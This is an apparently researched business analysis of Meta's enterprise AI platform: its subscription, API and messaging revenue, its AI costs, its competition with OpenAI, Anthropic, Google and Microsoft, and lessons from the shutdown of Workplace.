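The shares still fell more than 9% in late trading and were down 20% for the year, according to Wheatley (2026), in *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*. Before the market opened the next morning, the fall had reached 12%. Revenue had grown 24% from a year earlier, compared with 30% in the previous quarter.

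Desai's departure is a poor explanation for that slowdown. He ran MongoDB for 59 of the quarter's 92 days, and the forecasts it issued while he was still in charge already implied slower growth, as Insider Monkey pointed out in October. Atlas, its cloud database, kept growing at 29%. Growth slowed most, from 36% to 10%, in a category that mainly covers Enterprise Advanced, the version customers run themselves. Sales of that version can vary by quarter with the timing of a few large contracts.

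So far, Piper Sandler looks right about the business but not about the share price. MongoDB beat its forecasts without Desai, but its shares did not regain most of the loss that followed his exit, as they should have if the market had overreacted. The December fall makes it hard to tell how much of the weakness reflects doubts about the leadership and how much reflects disappointment over growth.

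Desai's departure could still hurt MongoDB in ways that these results came too early to show. Insider Monkey was more concerned about the state of MongoDB's organisation than about its forecasts. Salespeople Desai recruited may leave, and a large customer may delay signing a long contract until it knows who will run the company. The quarter that ends on 31 January 2027 will be MongoDB's first full one without him, and the company expects revenue of $814 million to $819 million.

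## How Meta expects the platform to make money

Desai's business is starting out very small in a company that depends on advertising for its revenue. On the third-quarter earnings call on 21 October, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the business would take years to develop and that further investment would depend on customer demand.

Estrada reports that Li hopes the platform will become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream", or regular income that does not depend on advertisers. Meta plans to earn it from subscriptions, APIs billed by use, and messaging. In July, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the company might also charge businesses for results or sell computing power directly.

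### Subscriptions

Individuals pay a fixed monthly price for heavier use of the Muse agent, and engineers or their employers pay for Muse Code plans. Meta also sells Meta One, a subscription that gives ordinary users, creators and businesses extra features and AI tools across its apps.

A subscriber pays the same amount each month, but Meta's computing costs rise with every task. At Muse Spark's blended API price of $2.00 per million tokens, $20 buys 10 million tokens, and the long coding session in the earlier example used 6.5 million. Meta's own cost per token is presumably lower than its list price, but a heavy user could still cost it more than $20 a month, and free users add to its costs.

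These costs already limit the business. In *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, Riley (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts Meta had not launched Muse globally because it takes so much computing power to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year. If a typical user costs $15 a month to serve, a tenfold improvement would reduce that to $1.50, and Meta could afford far more free users.

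Zuckerberg also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). In the third quarter, Meta earned about $17 in advertising for each of the 3.64 billion people who used its apps daily. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $60 a quarter, so about 29% of Muse users would have to subscribe to match that average. The share needed in practice is higher, because Muse's users are in the United States and Canada, where Meta earns much more from advertising per person than elsewhere.

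### APIs billed by use

Developers and companies pay by the token, so Meta's revenue rises with use, as do its costs for chips and electricity. This makes heavy use less of a risk than it would be with a subscription. Meta's profit depends on the difference between the price of a token and the cost of producing it.

In July, Li said Meta was "encouraged by the initial results" of the API. Meta had just made Muse Spark available to US developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, and planned to add more sales channels and countries.

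Revenue may grow more slowly than token use. Once its free period ends on 15 December, Muse Ember 1.1 will cost about 7% as much as Muse Spark for the same mix of tokens. Muse Code customers who choose the Contributor rate pay even less in exchange for giving Meta training data, which may be valuable to Meta but does not count as revenue.

### Messaging

Businesses pay Meta to deliver some of their WhatsApp messages, and those that use the platform version of Meta Business Agent also pay for the tokens used to generate its replies. Meta earns more from an AI reply than from an ordinary message, but the reply also costs more to produce because the model has to process the business's instructions and the conversation. Meta doesn't charge for the agent's cached tokens, so it covers their cost itself.

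In the second quarter, non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps reached $1 billion for the first time, up 73% from a year earlier. Li attributed the growth mainly to paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Most of that business existed before Meta began charging for its agent in August, so the revenue shows that companies will pay to reach customers on WhatsApp, but it does not yet show that they will pay for Meta's agent to reply to those customers.

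Li's best example of demand for the agent was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Its agent handles the whole booking, from choosing a car to payment. Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp in one month than in the same period a year earlier, and said the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. Some of the increase in bookings may have come from customers who switched from Movida's website to WhatsApp or who responded to advertising.

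### Payment by results and the sale of computing power

Zuckerberg expects more of these products to work like Meta's advertising system, in which "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". The clothes shop in the earlier example pays about $148 a month whether or not its agent sells anything. If Meta instead charged $2.50 per completed order, it would receive $150 for 60 orders, but if there were no orders it would receive nothing and still have to pay for the computing.

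Charging a fee for each sale the agent causes would make the agent easier to sell to a cautious shop owner, but the shop and Meta would need to agree on which sales those were. A customer who had already decided to buy a shirt might ask the agent one question, and the shop would then pay a fee for a sale it would have made anyway.

Zuckerberg also wants to run an auction for Meta's computing power, like the one for its advertising space. When computing power is scarce, Meta could give priority to the tasks that businesses value most.

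Meta could also rent out its computers. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was receiving many offers for its computing capacity at a significant premium over what it had paid. But he expected "a significantly higher margin" from selling AI services, and thought it would be foolish to sell all the capacity for a short-term profit. Meta can use the offers as a benchmark for its API, which is a poor use of a computer if it earns less from it than a renter would pay.

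### What AI cost Meta in the third quarter

The platform's possible revenue is small next to what Meta now spends. The table uses Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026) and the capital expenditure that Estrada reports. The last column excludes a $9.9 billion charge for an agreement with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | 2026 without the legal charge |
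|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

The legal charge explains most of the fall in operating margin and is unrelated to AI. Without it, expenses still rose 36%, while revenue rose 26%. Estrada links the increase to infrastructure and to "third-party AI token costs", which are what Meta pays to use other companies' models. The $41.7 billion also includes ordinary costs such as Instagram employees' salaries, so it doesn't measure AI spending alone.

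The charge is a one-time item, but Meta's legal costs recur. Meta recorded $2.4 billion in legal charges in the second quarter. On the day of the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta plans to appeal.

Adding capital expenditure to the quarter's expenses would be misleading, because Meta pays for a server up front but spreads the cost over the server's useful life as depreciation. Meta forecasts capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. If it spread the midpoint, $140 billion, evenly over six years, those purchases would add about $5.8 billion to expenses each quarter. The actual amount will differ because buildings last much longer than servers, but much of the cost of this year's construction will reduce profits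 in later years.

The cash has already gone. Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion in the quarter, $2.1 billion less than its capital expenditure.

### How much customers would have to use

At Muse Spark's blended price of $2.00 per million tokens, which assumes three input tokens for every output token, $1 billion of API revenue requires:

$1 billion ÷ $2.00 × 1 million tokens = 500 trillion tokens

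One percent of Meta's third-quarter revenue is $646 million. To earn that from the API in a quarter, Meta would have to sell:

$646 million ÷ $2.00 × 1 million tokens = 323 trillion tokens

That is about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. Reaching that volume would take about 224,000 companies with support desks like the one in the earlier example, each handling 100,000 conversations a month.

The calculation assumes every customer pays Muse Spark's standard price, with no discount for cached text. A different mix of customers would greatly change the result.

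| What customers buy | Average price per million tokens | Tokens needed for $646 million |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $8.00 | 81 trillion |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $2.00 | 323 trillion |
| Muse Spark 1.3, in long coding sessions with most input cached | $0.63 | About 1,020 trillion |
| Muse Ember 1.1, after 15 December | $0.14 | About 4,600 trillion |

Meta could also earn the same $646 million from its other products. At $20 a month, it would need 10.8 million subscribers for the whole quarter, slightly more than the number of people who had set up Muse by 21 October. Insider Monkey's *Meta's (META) Muse Math* similarly estimates $2.4 billion a year from 10 million paying users, but many of Muse's current users are probably on the free plan.

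To earn $646 million from Meta Business Agent at 4 to 5 cents a reply, Meta would need to sell 13 billion to 16 billion replies, or 140 million to 176 million a day. Meta counts more than a billion active conversations with businesses every day, so it would need roughly one paid AI reply for every six or seven conversations. It would not have to find new users to reach that number, so messaging looks like the most plausible of the three routes to meaningful revenue.

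Meta's published results also show that the four products must have earned considerably less than $1.54 billion in the third quarter. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion, and the $1.54 billion from everything else included smart glasses, virtual-reality headsets and all paid WhatsApp messages.

### From revenue to profit

Even $646 million of extra revenue could leave Meta with little or no profit. If Meta spent $1.50 to process tokens it sold for $2.00, it would have about $162 million left to pay for sales staff, customer support and training new models.

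The platform might need roughly $4.7 billion a year in revenue to cover its equipment and running costs, before any contribution to training. This assumes that it uses a tenth of the computing capacity Meta buys in 2026. That share would cost $14 billion, or about $2.3 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. It also assumes that electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue. The $4.7 billion is about 1.8% of Meta's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The platform could therefore cover these costs while remaining a minor part of the company, but at close to that size it could not pay for the whole AI programme.

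Some of the platform's financial benefit to Meta may come from savings rather than revenue. Zuckerberg said Meta builds coding and productivity tools partly because it needs them itself. If its engineers use Muse Code instead of other companies' paid models, Meta saves money even if it sells few subscriptions.

### Can the platform justify the spending?

Investors who favour the platform argue that Meta's AI could earn money in markets its advertising business does not reach. In August, when Meta's shares were about 27% below their 2025 high, Insider Monkey's *Meta Is Down 27%. One Analyst Sees a $22 Billion AI Business* presented one analyst's case that the market was overlooking a large AI business. After the September launch, Insider Monkey's *Meta’s Enterprise Push Could Turn AI From a SaaS Feature* suggested that Meta could compete with sellers of business software. If it did, it could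 win part of companies' software budgets as well as their spending on tokens.

Another argument for the platform is that it would spread Meta's risks. Companies tend to cut advertising in a recession, but a customer that has built its billing system on Muse API is unlikely to stop using the API when the economy slows. The teenage mental-health cases also threaten the apps that carry Meta's ads.

But investors still lack the evidence they want. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, wrote before the October results that investors wanted clarity on how the spending would translate into shareholder returns. On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which new product would be the first to show a measurable return in 2026 and 2027. Zuckerberg did not choose one and said he expected "meaningful growth in all of these areas". He also acknowledged that selling productivity tools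 to companies was a "somewhat different muscle" for Meta.

Meta already has results that support the case for advertising. In the third quarter, its average price per ad rose 14% and it showed 10% more ads. Li said in July that AI improvements had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. These are Meta's own measurements, and a stronger economy also helped raise prices. But even a 1% increase in advertising revenue from AI would bring Meta about $631 million a quarter without any new customers, almost as much as it would earn from 323 trillion API tokens.

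Advertising will almost certainly pay for most of Meta's AI spending for the next few years, but it no longer covers all of it, so Meta is also looking for outside money. It has formed a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a data center in Texas, and in October it announced a new class of nonvoting shares, which it can use to help fund construction. At the end of June, Meta had $83.7 billion of debt and $90.3 billion in cash and securities.

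Li's promise to follow customer demand applies to only part of the spending. In July she said that Meta aimed to maximise its computing capacity in 2026 and 2027, long before it could know whether the platform would succeed. Meta can still adjust how many salespeople and support engineers it hires for Desai's business, and how many servers it buys from 2028 onward. Li said Meta was building the data centers and networks first so that it could base those later server purchases on the pace of AI adoption.

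Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. The midpoint is $9.9 billion above third-quarter revenue, an increase more than six times as large as Meta's third-quarter revenue from outside advertising. Much of the increase is seasonal, since advertisers spend heavily before Christmas.

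## Competition with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others

Meta's models and coding agent are now good enough for a company to compare them with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta is further behind on the other things large buyers expect, such as administrator controls and a choice of clouds. Its main advantage is that many businesses already use its apps. But OpenAI and Anthropic seem to earn most of their enterprise revenue from a small group of technology and finance firms, which can choose from several suppliers.

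### What a company can buy from each supplier

| Supplier | Models | Coding agent | Assistant or agent for staff | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and others | Muse Code | Muse, through personal accounts | Meta's API; outside hosts for Muse Spark Open |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family | Codex | ChatGPT and Dots | OpenAI's API; Microsoft's cloud |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude Code | Claude | Anthropic's API; Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
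| Google | Gemini | Gemini's coding tools | Gemini in Google Workspace | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Its own, OpenAI's and Anthropic's | GitHub Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft's cloud, Azure |

An AI company can win or lose a sale depending on which clouds offer its models. According to Sacra, developers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, or directly from Anthropic. A bank that already buys computing from Amazon can therefore add Claude under a contract its lawyers know. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back in this area, and that Anthropic had shown her how much a company can gain by selling through other clouds (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). She expects such deals to help OpenAI's growth in 2027. Meta's terms have covered authorised cloud providers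 since October, so it may also be planning to sell through other clouds.

Meta is furthest behind in administrator controls. OpenAI has sold a business version of ChatGPT with single sign-on and central administration since 2023, and Anthropic followed with one for Claude in 2024. Microsoft and Google can use the staff accounts and permissions that a company has already set up for email and documents. If the insurer's claims handler resigns, closing her Microsoft account also ends her access to Copilot. Meta has not described anything similar for Muse.

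OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have recently built teams of engineers who work inside customers' offices. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI set up a majority-owned subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. Anthropic formed a similar venture with Wall Street firms in May, and Google Cloud announced its own team. Microsoft has long used consultants and partner firms for such work. Meta's Enterprise Solutions team, whose size is not public, is to include data engineers to prepare customers' data and software engineers to connect Meta's products to customers' systems.

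### Dots, the closest rival to Muse

Like Muse, OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

Muse had a free plan from the start, which probably helped it reach 10 million users in six weeks. Analysts cited by KSL said it could be the biggest US app launch since ChatGPT. But OpenAI has a much larger audience for Dots. Its products have 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers.

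OpenAI is also better placed to bring its agent into offices, because many companies already pay for ChatGPT accounts. Friar said that OpenAI was starting to introduce assistants such as Dots into companies, but she did not say how many customers it had for them. As with Muse, it is therefore unclear how much of the use is for work.

Like Resy, other businesses refuse to deal with agents. United Airlines and eBay were among the companies moving to block them in November, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Whichever agent the owner of the design studio pays for, she may have to book a United flight herself.

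### How each company reaches buyers

Microsoft sells AI to companies that already use its software. Metavert's *Microsoft vs Meta* describes Copilot as part of the whole Office suite, and Microsoft also owns GitHub, where many programmers store their code. Google does much the same with Google Cloud and its office suite, Workspace. Either company can add AI to a customer's existing contract, and staff find it in programs they already use.

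OpenAI and Anthropic had no existing office software to build on. They won business mainly with their models and coding tools, which engineers could try before their employers signed a contract. Both are now expanding into the older companies' markets. Rike and Buchanan report that Anthropic launched applications in November that compete with Google's and Microsoft's.

Meta competes through its advertisers and messaging apps. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, described the billion daily conversations between people and businesses on Meta's apps as distribution that "Microsoft and OpenAI cannot replicate". No rival can copy WhatsApp, but OpenAI is trying to build direct relationships with businesses. In November it announced Businesses in ChatGPT, where companies can store information about themselves and learn about users.

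Meta's reach should help it most with a small business such as a hair salon, where the owner buys the advertisements, answers the messages and chooses the software. At an insurer, the marketing department buys Instagram advertisements, while the technology department chooses coding tools and has its own budget and suppliers. A good relationship with the marketing department gives Meta an introduction to the technology department, but probably little more.

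#### Customer service

Meta also has to compete with Salesforce, whose software many large companies use to keep customer records. *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026), from CIO.com, cites experts who said Meta had to prove it was different from Salesforce, Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow.

Salesforce's Agentforce agent can work directly with the records a company already keeps in Salesforce. Meta starts with the customer conversation and has to connect its agent to the company's records. TechCentral reports that companies can deploy Meta's agents in outside systems such as Zendesk and the shopping platform Shopee, so Meta also competes for conversations outside its own apps.

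Meta's agent looks cheaper than Salesforce's for simple questions. Four replies from it cost about 16 to 20 cents, whereas Salesforce charged $2 per conversation when it launched Agentforce in 2024. Salesforce has since added other ways to pay, so a buyer would need current quotes from both companies to compare them. Meta's price doesn't matter to the insurer, however, because Meta excludes finance companies from the platform version.

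### Who has the customers now

The public figures give a fairly clear picture of Anthropic and OpenAI, a partial one of Google, and almost nothing on Meta.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion | Not comparable | Not given |
| Share of companies' API spending, 2026, estimated by Menlo Ventures | 55% | 31% | 9% | Not given |
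| Share of Ramp's business customers that paid the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given | 6.3% |

The revenue figures, which include consumer revenue, come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Friar said that business customers now bring in half of OpenAI's revenue, or about $5 billion a quarter, double the previous quarter's amount. OpenAI's total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so if business revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, consumer revenue grew by about 20%, which matches the rate she gave.

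Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put companies' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80% in June. If that share held in the third quarter, companies paid Anthropic nearly $14 billion that quarter.

The gap between the two is probably smaller than it looks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its share of sales through some partners. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic would still report $100.

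Even on the stricter method, OpenAI's business revenue was more than three times the $1.54 billion that Meta earned from everything except advertising. But OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter and depends on investors, while Meta can pay for a slow start out of its advertising profits.

The API shares warrant more caution because they come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) leaves about 5% of spending for all other suppliers, including Meta. Meta's paid API was less than three months old at the end of September, so a tiny share would not be surprising.

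Ramp, which provides company cards and payment software, counts a business as a customer of an AI company if the business paid that company anything during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. This method misses free use and probably misses AI included in office or cloud contracts, so it likely understates use of Google's and Microsoft's AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives no figure for Meta, and one would be hard to produce from card payments alone because so many businesses already pay Meta for advertising.

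### Is the market still open?

On the October earnings call, Susan Li said that Meta did not believe "traditional enterprise companies have this locked down". According to Estrada, she reasoned that some of the leading suppliers did not exist a few years ago and succeeded after investing heavily in models, and that Meta has now made the same kind of investment.

Anthropic started in 2021, and by June it counted eight of the ten largest US companies by revenue among its customers. Menlo estimates that companies built around AI have 96% of the market for coding agents. It also estimates that 55% of new AI spending comes from new budgets, so suppliers don't have to take all of it from older software or wages. In June, The Information reported that Google and Microsoft had teamed up against Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that Google's and Microsoft's customers have alternatives.

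Companies also buy from more than one supplier. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models. Ramp's data support this. In October, 56.8% of its businesses paid for some kind of AI, so the share that paid both Anthropic and OpenAI was at least:

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

That is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. For them, adding a third supplier would not mean dropping the first.

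SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has shown that a latecomer can win business customers. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month. Kharazian credits a good coding tool, a popular consumer agent and a lot of computing power. Meta has all three, so this is probably the most encouraging evidence for Li's case, although SpaceXAI now also competes for the same customers.

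Li's argument is weaker where she infers success from investment. Google has also spent heavily on models, and it has a large cloud business and an office suite, yet Menlo estimates that its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Good models and existing customers therefore do not guarantee that a supplier will keep its share. Google's API revenue may still have grown. If API spending rose as fast as Menlo's total for AI deployment, which increased 5.4 times, that revenue more than doubled.

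#### Switching costs depend on the product

A company can change the model behind an API in an afternoon, and many do. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes Ramp data from the summer in which businesses moved between suppliers according to performance, price and restrictions on data. This gives Meta a chance to win customers, but they can leave just as quickly. Switching also keeps prices low. The average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell 21% in one month.

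An agent that works across a company's email, files and customer records is much harder to replace. Someone has to connect each system, set permissions and retrain staff. Before that, the security department has to find out where the data goes, who can read it and what happens after a breach, which can take months. Older suppliers passed these reviews long ago and have kept much of this market. Menlo puts their share of AI spending at 91% for IT departments, 88% for data science and 68% for human resources, and says their share grew in all three.

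#### Trust and price

Constellation Research's *Will enterprises learn to love Meta AI models again?* identifies trust as the main obstacle. Large cloud companies added Llama to their lists of models, and then Meta pulled back and changed its strategy. Companies that built on Llama may want assurance that Meta will not do that again. Meta must also persuade buyers that an advertising company will not use their data for its own purposes, and the Muse Code subscriptions that allow training by default will not help.

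Constellation Research still expects companies to accept Meta's models. It argues that companies have "little to no loyalty" after unexpectedly large AI bills, and that regulated industries may prefer an American open model to the leading open models, which are Chinese. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)). The anecdote is second-hand and surely extreme, but it helps explain why finance departments are looking for cheaper models. Meta can offer one, as can OpenAI and Anthropic now that their small models cost about the same as Ember.

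#### Where the money is

Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business in the whole sample spends $16.32. A $20 Muse subscription for every employee would more than double the median business's spending.

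The businesses Meta reaches most easily spend very little on AI, so to grow through its existing customers, Meta has to persuade them to spend more. Businesses that already spend a lot have engineers who will compare Muse Code closely with Claude Code.

One promising sign for Meta is that customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Engineering still accounted for 72%, but its spending was below its summer peak. Kharazian thinks companies may be buying customer-service chatbots, and expects this kind of work to favour fast, cheap models. Meta Business Agent and Ember fit that description quite well.

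### What happened to Workplace

Meta's limited experience of selling business software comes mostly from Workplace, a private version of Facebook for a company's staff, with a news feed, groups and chat. Meta announced it in 2015 as Facebook at Work and launched it publicly a year later, according to Social Media Today. Its main attraction was that employees who knew Facebook needed almost no training. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Workplace connected to more than 80 other services, including Salesforce and Google Drive, and let companies build bots to answer common technical questions.

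Very large companies bought Workplace by Meta, including Nestlé, McDonald's and the insurer Zurich, according to The Stack. Josh Bersin's *Goodbye To Workplace by Meta, Hello To Workvivo by Zoom* calls the product very successful, especially among people who do not work at a desk. Farmers Insurance told Bersin that Workplace was the only company tool its employees could learn immediately.

Workplace had 7 million paid subscribers in 2021, 40% more than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Meta Shuts Down 'Workplace' App, Focused On AI*. Verdict noted that Meta was still advertising the same figure in 2024, which suggests growth had largely stopped. At $4 a month, the price of a standard plan in 2021, 7 million subscribers would have paid $336 million a year, only about 0.3% of Meta's revenue that year.

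Meta announced the closure of Workplace on 14 May 2024 and said it wanted to concentrate on AI and the metaverse. UC Today's *Meta Closes Workplace, Endorses Zoom’s Workvivo As Alternative* cites a source who told TechCrunch that growth had slowed after the pandemic, several important employees had left, and Meta wanted to cut projects outside its core business. Slack and Microsoft Teams had also become much better known. One industry analyst recalled saying two weeks earlier that he did not think Workplace still existed.

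According to Constellation Research, customers could use the service normally until the end of August 2025, at half price for the last year, and then had nine months in which they could only read and download their data. Meta recommended Workvivo, a similar product owned by Zoom. The shutdown date was 1 June 2026, two days before Meta launched its Business Agent worldwide.

The Muse agent is the part of Meta Enterprise Platform most comparable to Workplace. Meta is again bringing something popular with consumers into offices, and Microsoft again has a rival product inside software that companies already pay for. ITPro's *Meta's Workplace productivity platform was always destined to fail* gives the harshest assessment of Workplace, but concedes that it competed well against Teams.

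Workplace's closure is a weaker precedent for the API and Muse Code. Workplace was a side project that Meta could close without affecting its other products, but Meta needs its models for its own apps and engineers and will keep developing them whether or not companies buy them. Desai also reports directly to Zuckerberg and has sold software to large companies before.

That protects the models better than it protects the business products built on them. Meta could keep improving Muse for consumers and lose interest in the administrator controls, support staff and long contracts that companies need. A buyer that connects an agent to its billing system should therefore ask for at least as much notice as Workplace customers had, and for a way to export its settings and records.

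### Customers since September

By early December, no company appeared to have publicly announced that it was a customer of Meta Enterprise Platform. Movida, Li's example, uses Meta Business Agent, which is older than the platform. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, which began hosting Muse Spark Open in October, are the closest to new named partners, but they also sell other companies' models.

Ten weeks is a short time to sign a large company, and many customers never let suppliers name them. Smaller businesses can sign up for the API or Muse Code online without any announcement. Still, Meta has held an earnings call since the launch and could have named a large new customer then.
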